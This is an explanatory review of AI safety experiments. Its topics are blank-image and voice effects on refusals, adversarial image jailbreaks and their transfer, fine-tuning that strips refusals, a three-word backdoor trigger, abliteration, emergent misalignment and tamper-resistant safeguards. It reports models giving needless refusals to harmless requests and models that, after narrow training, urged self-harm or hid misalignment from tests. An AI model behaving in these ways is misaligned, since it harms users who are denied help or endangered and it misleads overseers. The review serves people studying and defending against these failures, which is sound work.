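The changes for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the last three models are small enough to be due to chance. On everyday, non-sensitive instructions, the blank image made almost no difference to three of the four hosted models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate rose from 1% to 14%. The sensitive questions in the table cover only deception and harassment, but the team also found extra refusals across subjects when it repeated the test with 300 questions from ten subject areas.

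Some extra caution would make sense if people attach pictures more often when asking for something dangerous. Zhang and colleagues could not check whether they do, but they point out that a sensible policy of this kind would not depend on the colour of a blank image. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 percentage points more often when the image was black than when it was white. Qwen3-VL refused 16 points more often with a large blank image than with a small one. Larger images take up more tokens, so the team also tested filler text of the same length. Refusals were 47% to 54% with filler text, no higher than with the plain request, but 73% to 86% with blank images of matching length.

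Telling a model to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 percentage points of the increase in the three hosted models that had one. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not reacted to the blank image, the same instruction raised refusals from 14% to 47%. With no image, a system message that referred to an attached file raised that model's refusals from 14% to 40%, while a message that didn't mention a file raised them by ten points.

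The extra caution did prevent some harmful answers. On a matching set of harmful requests, the blank image cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of harmful answers from 18% to zero, and those of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 5 or 6 percentage points. But the blank image made two open-weight models less safe, raising Pixtral 12B's rate from 48% to 81% and LLaVA-1.5 7B's by 39 points.

Anyone with an account could have found the effect in the hosted models, but the open weights helped to establish its source. A hosted service may run a separate filter, and an outsider cannot tell whether the filter or the model refused a request. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL on their own machines without a filter and still found the effect. They also compared Gemma 3 12B on their machines with the same model on Amazon's service, and refusal rates differed by at most three points. In these models, at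 least, the behaviour is in the weights, so everyone who downloads them gets it.

These results make many earlier safety scores harder to interpret. A score based only on written requests may not hold when users attach photographs. Comparing written requests with pictorial ones may also mix the effect of what a picture shows with the effect of including any picture. Lee and colleagues' figures of 54.4% and 96.2% have this problem, because the two tests used different requests and only one used pictures. Lee and colleagues used training data from the project that produced LLaVA-1.5, so adding even a blank image might produce much of the gap. The same doubt applies to Gulati and Raval's finding that image tests exposed more damage from fine-tuning than text tests did.

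Testers can easily separate the effect of a blank image from that of the real picture by sending each request as text alone, with a blank image, and with the real picture. They should report all three results, along with the size and colour of the blank image. Zhang and colleagues did not test natural photographs, which may not have the same effect as a plain white image. They also found no label that predicts which models are affected. Of three generations of one model family, only the newest showed a clear effect.

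### What a voice adds

Speech carries information that a transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's age and mood and who else is in the room. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use this information. They compared three open speech models (Qwen3-Omni, MiMo-Audio and Kimi-Audio) with three closed ones, in English and Chinese.

When the danger was in the words, the models refused spoken requests about as often as written ones. Every open model refused more than 91% of plainly harmful requests. But attempts to persuade a model over several turns made it less likely to refuse, both in speech and in writing.

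The results were much worse when the words were harmless and only the voice indicated danger. In one test, a child asks how to use a power drill to make holes in a wall. The researchers wanted the model to notice that it was talking to a child and suggest finding an adult. Qwen3-Omni acknowledged the child in only 0.5% of such cases and gave a direct answer in 98.2%. Yet it was right 90% of the time when the researchers asked whether the speaker in the same recordings was a child or an adult.

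The closed models had the same weakness. GPT-4o-Audio answered the child directly every time, and Gemini 3 Pro took account of the child in 39.5% of cases. Adding a written note that the speaker was a child raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure to 85%, and raised the figure for a version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before it answers from 18.5% to 58%. These models could usually identify a child's voice, and they often gave a suitable answer with the note, but they did so much less often from the voice alone. Kimi-Audio and MiMo-Audio failed at an earlier stage, because they recognised a child's voice in only about 1% of the recordings.

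Every model got a reminder that the right answer might depend on the speaker or the background, which made the test more lenient. However, the scoring was strict, and a cautious answer that did not mention the child earned no credit. This matters for Kimi-Audio, whose answers were often too vague to classify. Most of the voices were synthetic. Wang and colleagues repeated some of the tests with human recordings and got averages within about three points of the originals, but those recordings did not include children as the main speaker.

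A speaker's emotional tone can also affect how often a model gives harmful answers. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, turned 520 harmful written requests into 8,320 recordings in a neutral voice and five emotional ones, and played them to eight open models and two closed ones. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful answers to 1.2% of the written requests, 3.3% of the neutral recordings and 8% of the angry ones. For strongly angry recordings, the figure was 16.9%. The emotion that produced the most harmful answers differed between models, so a tester who tries only angry voices will miss problems in some of them.

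Feng and colleagues concluded that most models are less safe with speech than with text, but their results for the open models are more mixed. Judged by the content of their answers, four of the eight open models gave harmful answers more often to speech than to text, and four did so less often. SALMONN 13B's rate of harmful answers rose from 48.5% on text to an average of 73.6% on speech, while Qwen2.5-Omni's fell from 1% to 0.2%. The results also depend heavily on the measure used. SALMONN 7B failed to refuse 87% of the spoken requests, but only 28% of its answers contained anything harmful.

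In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) offer a reason why models that refuse written requests often refuse spoken ones too. Using the weights of five open audio models, they found that each model's tendency to refuse depended mainly on the middle and later layers of its language model. The connection between the audio encoder and the language model had little effect, as far as they tested it. The refusals therefore seem to be largely inherited from the text model. This may also explain why using a child's voice changes the models' refusals so little, because a model that learned to refuse from text learned to react to words. Foo and Lee did not test that explanation, and they used only synthetic speech that read written prompts aloud.

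A silent recording is the audio counterpart of the blank picture. *When Silence Matters* (2025) reports that adding one to a written problem disrupted audio models' reasoning as much as artificial noise did. The study measured correct answers, so it doesn't show whether silence also changes refusals. Refusals in audio models do depend on more than the request. According to *AOR-Bench* (2026), instructions that stressed safety generally made the models refuse more harmless requests, and instructions that stressed helpfulness tended to make them refuse fewer.

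### Why the weights matter to testers and attackers

Anyone can send a blank picture or a recording to a hosted model. Someone who has the weights can also calculate how each pixel affects the answer.

A picture resized for Gemma 3 4B has three colour values for each pixel, or 2,408,448 numbers in all. A tester may want to know how each value affects the probability, P, that the model starts its answer with a refusal. For a colour value x, the derivative ∂P/∂x measures how fast P changes with x. With the weights, software can calculate all 2.4 million derivatives by working backwards through the network once, much as it does in training. A tester using a hosted service could estimate them by changing one value at a time, but that would take more than 2.4 million queries for a single picture. Other methods need fewer queries, but they are less exact, and the provider may notice the traffic.

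Images suit this kind of analysis better than text because a colour value can change by an amount too small to see, while a word can only be replaced by another word.

Testers can use the derivatives to find which parts of a picture caused a refusal. They can also search for the pictures that make a model behave worst, which ordinary testing might miss, and check whether a repair still works on them. Attackers can run the same search to make a picture that stops a model from refusing. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, first released in 2023. Using only a small collection of insulting text, they prepared a single picture that could make a model follow a wide range of harmful instructions, well beyond insults, that it would otherwise have refused.

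An attacker who has the weights rarely needs such a picture, however, because they can remove the refusals from the model itself. The picture is more useful against a model that someone else controls, such as a company's chatbot, so its danger depends largely on whether a picture made with one model works on another.

### Whether faults carry over to closed models

At first, images made to jailbreak one model seemed mostly not to work on others. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open vision-language models. Images prepared against one model always worked on that model but hardly ever on any other, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. Images prepared against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on the rest.

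The exceptions were closely related models that had started from the same weights and shared much of the same training data. The team prepared a picture against one model and tried it on three such relatives. It raised their scores, which measured how harmful and useful the answers were, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the original target. A picture prepared against eight close relatives of a model brought that model's score near the maximum.

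This is a particular concern for open models because the public makes so many altered copies of them. A company that builds a product on a lightly fine-tuned open model may be vulnerable to pictures prepared using the public original. Further training seems to help. A picture that worked on an early version of one model had lost most of its effect after the model had gone through its training data three times.

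Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, try to explain why text attacks transfer between models much more easily than image attacks. They consider two networks that always give the same output for the same input but represent information differently inside, as if one network's vectors were a rotated version of the other's. Any change to the input affects both networks equally, but a change made directly to the first network's vectors usually has little effect when applied to the second's. If the vectors have H numbers and the rotation is random, the average size of the effect is about √(2/(πH)) of the original. For vectors of 2,560 numbers, as in Gemma 3 4B, that is 1.6%, and the effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one.

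Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts more like a change to the internal vectors, because each model converts pictures into vectors in its own way. That would explain why sharing an image encoder did not help, since each model still had its own projection from the encoder to the decoder. Consistent with this, they found that pictures could transfer between models whose internal vectors were similar enough. The argument best fits models with a separate image encoder and may not apply to newer models without one, such as Gemma 4 12B.

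Later studies report more success. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) describes altered pictures that also worked on closed models of the time, such as GPT-4.5. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report much better transfer between models than earlier methods achieved. Schaeffer and colleagues were careful not to claim that such attacks were impossible, and a company with a closed model would be unwise to rely on the team's failure to find them.

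Open and closed models can also share a general weakness even when no particular picture works on both. Qwen3-VL and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both refused many more harmless questions when a blank image was attached, and Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o-Audio both ignored the child's voice. Tests on an open model can therefore suggest what to look for in a closed one, but they cannot establish what the closed one will do. For example, the same blank image made Claude more cautious but Pixtral more dangerous.

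### How often a fault causes harm

These experiments can show that a particular model has a fault and how often the fault appears in the test. How much harm the fault causes in the real world also depends on how many people use the model and what they ask it.

If people sent SALMONN 13B 10,000 harmful spoken requests a year and Qwen2.5-Omni 10 million (both numbers are invented), SALMONN 13B would give about 7,400 harmful answers and Qwen2.5-Omni about 24,000, at the average rates that Feng and colleagues measured. Qwen2.5-Omni would give more than three times as many harmful answers even though it did far better in the test.

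The share of requests that are harmful matters just as much. Suppose people send 10,000 sensitive requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a picture attached, and 1% of the requests are harmful. If every picture had the same effect as Zhang and colleagues' blank image, the model would refuse 5,049 more of the 9,900 harmless requests and give 18 fewer harmful answers to the other 100. That is about 280 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented. If half the requests were harmful, there would be fewer than three.

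Even a harmful answer may do no damage. The child with the drill may have a parent in the room, or the advice may be no worse than what is printed on the box. Test requests are also a poor sample of real ones, since researchers choose them to provoke failures. A company that hosts a model can estimate what people really ask from its own traffic, but nobody can make that estimate for copies that people run privately.

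## Experiments on what fine-tuning does to a model's behaviour

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. It can also make the model give harmful answers to ordinary questions, which a test of refusals may not detect. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly with written questions.

### Losing refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how little training it takes to undo a model's refusals. They used two text-only models: Meta's open-weight Llama-2 7B Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune by uploading examples. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after training, based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers graded 5.

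| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful answers | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful answers | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples stressing obedience (worst run) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, ordinary instructions | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, questions about pictures | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

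None of the test requests appeared among the harmful training examples, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general, not just to repeat ten bad answers. Training on those ten examples cost less than 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took only five updates to the weights for Llama-2.

OpenAI's checks on uploaded examples did not stop the attacks. Its public moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 harmful instructions. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples when asked to grade them, so a better filter was possible. But neither the tool nor GPT-4 flagged the ten examples stressing obedience, which contained nothing harmful.

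A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) concluded that hosted fine-tuning brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The provider can still test the retrained model and withdraw it. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, so OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have changed since.

The last three rows of the table are more relevant to users who mean no harm. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions and answers, yet training on them made both models more likely to answer dangerous requests. The team suggests that the models may partly forget their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with learning to refuse. Llama-2 refused even less often when careless settings made each adjustment to the weights larger or based it on fewer examples.

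LLaVA-Instruct was the only multimodal dataset. The team connected an image encoder to Llama-2 and trained the model to answer questions about pictures, but the harmful test requests were text only. Lee and colleagues found a larger loss of safety after similar visual training, but they used different test requests, so the two results are not directly comparable.

Adding 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful examples used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its rate of harmful responses from 91.8% to 23%. When the fine-tuning data was the Alpaca dataset, adding 1,000 refusals cut the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. No mixture restored the original model's safety. Only a company that hosts the model could require everyone who fine-tunes it to include refusals.

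### Faults that appear only on cue

Someone who passes on an altered model may want it to look safe. Qi and colleagues tested this by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each contained the same three-word phrase, and 100 refusals that didn't. This created a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the phrase, the model gave answers rated most harmful to 4.2% of test requests, not far above the original model's 1.8%. Adding the phrase to the same requests raised the figure to 63.3%.

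Adding testers does little to expose such a fault. A vocabulary of only 10,000 words allows 10,000³, or a trillion, three-word phrases, so random guessing will almost never find the right one. The training examples would reveal the phrase, because it recurs in the harmful ones, but an altered copy of the model can circulate without those examples.

### Tampering with newer models

Newer models have not held up much better than Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used text-only tests to try nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two methods were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, and the other seven were meant to do damage. For each model and method, software tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result. Another program scored the answers to dangerous requests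 from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing each answer was.

The team ruled out settings that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by more than a tenth. Without this rule, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3 8B scored only 18% on that test, down from 59%, so its dangerous advice would probably have been unreliable too.

With the rule in place, at least one method raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74, including the scores of five models with extra protection against tampering. LoRA raised scores almost as much as full fine-tuning, to an average of 0.81 compared with 0.82, so attackers lose little by using the cheaper method. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less.

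Larger models were no safer in a few preliminary trials. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and the 8B version scored 0.83, while Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and its 8B version scored 0.81. These scores combine willingness to answer with skill at answering, so the larger models may have scored higher partly because they write better answers. Better answers would make them more dangerous after tampering, even if they refused just as often.

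Hossain and colleagues also list abliteration among the methods that have made tampering easier. It relies on a finding by Arditi and others that a single direction in a language model's internal vectors largely controls whether the model refuses. Editing the weights to cancel that direction removes most refusals without teaching the model any harmful answers.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals usually does harm only when someone asks for something dangerous. Betley and colleagues discovered that fine-tuning can also cause harmful answers to innocent questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley's team trained GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued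 for wiping out humanity.

Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by fine-tuning, that meets three conditions. The behaviour must appear on questions outside the subject of the training, its harmful content must also lie outside that subject, and it must not result merely from a loss of ability. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice shows emergent misalignment if it starts recommending fraud, but not if it only gives more bad medical advice.

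Researchers still disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that the training strengthens a villainous character that the model had already learned to imitate. Another is that the model picks up on the intention implied by the training examples. A third is that the effect comes from the training process itself. In support of the second explanation, Betley's team trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *An Emergent Mirage* that comparison datasets of this kind did not produce the effect. Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data, so nobody can yet test one against another.

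Emergent misalignment and loss of refusals need separate tests. When Rao and colleagues gave their misaligned model a standard set of dangerous requests, they saw no strong sign of a problem. The model had changed mainly in how it answered harmless questions. A developer who tests a fine-tuned model only for refusals could therefore miss the change.

### A vision-language model trained on racist answers

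The main multimodal experiment is Gulati and Raval's work with Gemma 3 4B, published in February 2026. They assembled about 1,800 photographs of faces, each with a leading question, a safe answer and a racist answer. A question might ask whether a teenager in the picture was already involved in crime. The photographs came from a public collection labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, and two other AI models wrote the questions and answers.

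Gulati and Raval trained Gemma on 1,500 of the racist answers in a single pass of 375 updates, with four answers per update. They then tested it with 150 written prompts on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and with 250 questions about everyday photographs.

Gemma answered every question three times, and another vision-language model, GLM-4.6V, gave each answer a misalignment score from 0 to 100. Gulati and Raval kept the highest (worst) of the three scores for each question and averaged these over all the questions. A result of 70 is therefore an average of worst scores and doesn't mean that 70% of the answers were harmful.

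| Model | Written prompts | Questions with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained, LoRA rank 8 | 1.19 | 39.12 |
| Retrained, LoRA rank 128 | 41.19 | 70.71 |

The original Gemma scored 1.37 on the questions with photographs, compared with 70.71 after fine-tuning at rank 128 and 71.38 at rank 256. Part of this increase came from scoring the worst of three answers. Averaging all three lowered the rank-128 score to 55.23, but scores still rose with rank and were still higher with photographs than without.

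At rank 8, tests that used only written prompts would have revealed almost nothing wrong with the model. This is the most useful result for people who check fine-tuned vision-language models, because many safety tests use only text. But it doesn't prove that pictures bring out misalignment in general. Every training example included a picture, so the questions with photographs were more like the training data.

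The judge's instructions may also have widened the gap. They listed misdescribing a picture as a possible sign of misalignment and required the judge to choose the higher range of scores when in doubt. In one case, the retrained model described a skydiving scene unrelated to the photograph, and the judge gave it 95. A model that has become worse at reading pictures could get high scores for that reason alone, and only on the questions with photographs. But misreading pictures can't explain all the results, because other answers that Gulati and Raval print are openly hostile or stereotyped.

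Another weakness is that Gulati and Raval measured the damage against the original Gemma, not against a copy trained on the safe answers to the same questions. That comparison would have separated the effect of the racism from the effect of training heavily on 1,500 machine-written answers, some of them barely grammatical.

### The figure for 10% harmful data

Gulati and Raval also trained models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. With 10% harmful data, they report a score of 39.12 ± 1.51 on the questions with photographs, compared with 70.71 when all the data was harmful. By this measure, the 10% mixture did more than half as much damage as the entirely harmful data. Someone who gathers training examples from the internet might not notice if one in ten were harmful.

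However, the paper also gives 39.12 ± 1.51 for the rank-8 model trained entirely on harmful data. The mixtures should all have used rank 128, so these were different models. It would be a remarkable coincidence for both their scores and their margins of error to match to two decimal places, so one result was probably copied in place of the other. The paper doesn't mention the match or include anything that shows which model the figure belongs to.

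The 10% result is too doubtful to use as a threshold until someone corrects or repeats the measurement. The rank-8 score is in doubt for the same reason, but the general rise with rank doesn't depend on it. The rank-128 results are unaffected.

### Looking for the damage inside the model

Gulati and Raval had the weights, so they could also look at the model's internal vectors. They recorded the vectors at a given layer while the retrained model handled many prompts, and used a standard method, singular value decomposition, to find the directions in which those vectors were largest. If σᵢ measures the vectors' overall size along direction i, the share that the first k directions account for is

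ρ(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²),

where r is the total number of directions. Although each vector in the language part of Gemma has 2,560 numbers, the first ten directions accounted for 60% to 70% of the total. In the vision part, fewer than five directions held most of it.

Gulati and Raval conclude that the misalignment occupies a small part of the model's internal space, which would make it easier to monitor and remove. Their calculation doesn't quite establish this, because it used the retrained model's vectors rather than the change that training made to them. A language model's vectors often have a lot in common whatever the prompt, so the same calculation on the original Gemma might give a similar percentage.

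*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal vectors before and after narrow training. The training shifted the vectors in moderately to highly similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. This fits the idea that narrow training affects a model's behaviour on other subjects because it makes the same internal changes there.

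### Two attempts at repair

Gulati and Raval tried two ways to repair the rank-128 model, and neither fully worked. They first trained it again on about 2,000 safe examples from another collection of pictures and text. They chose examples unrelated to faces or race because someone who finds a misaligned model may not know what caused the problem. The score on questions with photographs fell from 70.71 to 40.79, still far above the original 1.37.

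Gulati and Raval's other method, steering, changes the vectors while the model is running, without changing the weights. For a set of prompts, they calculated the average difference, c, between the retrained model's vectors and the original's at one layer. They then replaced each vector h in the retrained model with h − αc, where α sets the strength. Setting α = 1 subtracts exactly the average change that the training made.

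At layer 20, the score fell to 55.34 with α = 1.1 and to 50.36 with α = 1.7. At layer 25, α = 1.1 worked equally well, but with α = 1.7 the score was higher, at 69.09, probably because the answers became less coherent. Reversing the vectors at layer 20, with α = −0.5, raised the score to 79.17. This is better evidence than the percentages above that the direction is related to the misalignment.

Steering has limited practical use here because calculating c requires the original model, and anyone who has that could use it instead. If the harmful LoRA add-on is still a separate file, they could also remove it. Steering would be useful mainly when the fine-tuning had also taught the model a valuable skill, and Gulati and Raval did not test whether steering preserves such skills.

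### When the length of an answer changes the result

Other researchers have found much quicker repairs, but these may be misleading. In July 2026, Rao and colleagues studied one text-only model, Qwen2.5 14B, using 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and also tried the opposite order. During training, they repeatedly asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and used a judge model to identify answers that were coherent but misaligned.

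Fine-tuning on risky advice soon made the model misaligned, as in earlier studies. Training it on 40 safe examples then seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved even when the team resumed training on the risky advice. The safe examples appeared to have protected it from becoming misaligned again.

The team then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the repaired model was no longer immune to being misaligned again by risky advice. The difference in length also explained most of the repair's apparent speed. Rao and colleagues did produce emergent misalignment themselves, but they argue that earlier studies may have made it look more robust than it is. They also did not find the sudden internal change that an earlier study had linked to its onset.

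This is also a reason for caution about Gulati and Raval's repair. In most of the examples they print, the racist answer is longer than the safe one, and their harmless retraining used a different set of answers. They don't report matching the lengths, so some of the fall from 70.71 to 40.79 might come from a change in the style of the answers.

Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some treatments for emergent misalignment only concealed it. The treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained a particular kind of context.

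### Eight behaviours in eight models

In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published a larger and better controlled study based on a benchmark called EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known or expected to cause misalignment, producing 104 fine-tuned models. Several of the eight, including Gemma 3 4B, can take images, but all 3,202 test items were text.

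EMERGE measures eight kinds of behaviour separately: abuse, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false statements and flattery. It leaves out any test item on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the 13 datasets, EMERGE also trains a comparison model on good answers to the same questions. These comparison models hardly change, which is strong evidence that the bad answers, rather than fine-tuning alone, caused the misalignment.

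That result is more reassuring about fine-tuning on harmless data than those of Qi and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues. The studies used different models, data and training settings, so it isn't clear why their results differ. One possibility is that training on carefully written good answers does less damage than training on a general collection such as Alpaca.

The benchmark divides the change in the rate of a bad behaviour by the largest increase that was possible. If r is the rate before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the score is (r′ − r) / (1 − r). A rise from 10% to 28% gives 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets, along with the change in the models' scores on tests of ability.

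| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.245 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.207 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.224 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.170 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | +0.3 |
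| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | +0.2 |

Gemma 3 4B became more misaligned here as well, so Gulati and Raval's result isn't limited to the faces or the judge they used. But the model also lost almost six points of ability, and Domingues and colleagues treat any loss above five as a warning that some apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

The two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, changed least. Gemma's result is encouraging except on deception, where the original models already had high rates. Qwen may have changed less because three quarters of its layers combine information across tokens with a different mechanism from the usual one, which the LoRA add-ons didn't alter. Full fine-tuning might affect it more.

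EMERGE also shows that a single score can miss changes in a model's behaviour. Many earlier studies asked a model the same eight questions and counted the misaligned answers. By that measure, training on insecure code had no effect on these eight models, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among pairs of retrained models with identical results on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Gulati and Raval also report a single average, which may not show whether Gemma became more racist, more dishonest or simply more confused.

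### What small models and judge scores leave uncertain

Gulati and Raval tested only one small model, but the text studies don't suggest that larger models are much better protected. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and emergent misalignment, and their 70-billion-parameter Llama changed more than most of the smaller models. But they left out mixture-of-experts models such as Inkling, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the results may not apply to those.

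Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so their margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. A second run might change the order of models with similar scores.

All these studies used AI models to judge most or all of the answers. Comparing a model before and after training cancels out some of a judge's errors, but not all. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If training raises the true share of harmful answers from 5% to 20%, the judge will report a rise from 9.25% to 22%, which is 12.75 points instead of the true 15. But if the training also makes harmless answers so strange that the judge wrongly flags 15% of them, the reported share will reach 30%, a rise of 20.75 points.

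Domingues and colleagues reduced this problem by using two judges from different companies and scoring coherence separately, though only one person checked the judges' work. Gulati and Raval used one judge and didn't score coherence separately, even though their retrained model sometimes gave very strange answers. Their scores are good evidence that the retrained Gemma behaved much worse than the original, but they don't reliably measure exactly how much worse.

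A fairly cheap experiment could settle several of these doubts. Researchers could train one copy of Gemma 3 4B on the racist answers and another on safe answers of the same length, repeat each training run several times, and ask both copies the same questions with and without a photograph. People who didn't know which copy had written each answer could then grade a sample of the answers, marking hostility and misread pictures separately. Similar experiments with spoken questions would also help, since none of these studies used sound.

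## Experiments on lasting safeguards and on repair

Because retraining can easily undo a model's refusals, developers who publish weights want to build in protection that survives it. Outsiders who find a faulty model want to repair it. Repair is easier because it only has to work for people who want it, while protection has to hold against someone trying to remove it.

### Why protection has to be in the weights

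Because a filter is a separate program, anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without the filter. The only protection left is whatever is built into the weights. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removing it burdensome. Researchers usually measure this burden in fine-tuning steps, each of which is an update to the weights. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimated that the best safeguards added after pre-training withstood a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most.

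### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can instead try to stop the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with text-only models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each one from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with or without documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter first searched for words from a list of technical terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training set passed this stage. In the two-stage version, a small language model then read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. The strictest version removed every flagged document, including many harmless ones. The two-stage filter took about a day and a half to run on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. The team estimated that the second stage, which accounted for most of the filter's computation, used 0.83%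 as much computation as training the model.

The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects that are related to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on scientific text about the same subjects. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pre-training. It also withstood training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which soon disabled one of the other safeguards.

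Ten thousand steps take little computing. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Those 34 processor-hours would cost less than 750 dollars even at the 22 dollars an hour that Hugging Face charges for a newer B300. O'Brien and colleagues accept this and suggest that good training text may be harder to get than computing time. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than 200,000 dollars, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, but they don't know how good the text has to be for an attack to work.

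Filtering also didn't stop the models from answering well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could supply what they lacked. A multimodal model could presumably read the same passage from a photograph, although the team tested only text. Adding a second safeguard, circuit breaking, made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

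Filtering training data also seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. A model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method, but not to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to tamper with. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has failed for some narrow scientific topics, and that one study found it ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

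### A challenge to the filtering result

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) argued in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it almost immediately.

The proof uses a model with a single weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model's answer is ax. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and gives no information about the correct answer. Its error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, moves a weight against the slope. With a step size of 1, one step moves a from 0 to 1, which makes the model's answer correct for every input.

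The way a model's weights are arranged can also change how fast it learns. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and answers abx for an input x. If a = 0 and b = 1, one step of gradient descent is again enough. If both weights are 0, the slope is zero in every direction, so gradient descent never changes them. Before training, the two versions give identical answers and contain equally little information.

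The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. If a and b are both 0.1, their product is 0.01. If a = 1 and b = 0.01, the product is the same, so the model gives the same answers. But a small training step changes the product by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 0.02 in the first case and 1.0001 in the second. The second version therefore starts learning about 50 times as fast.

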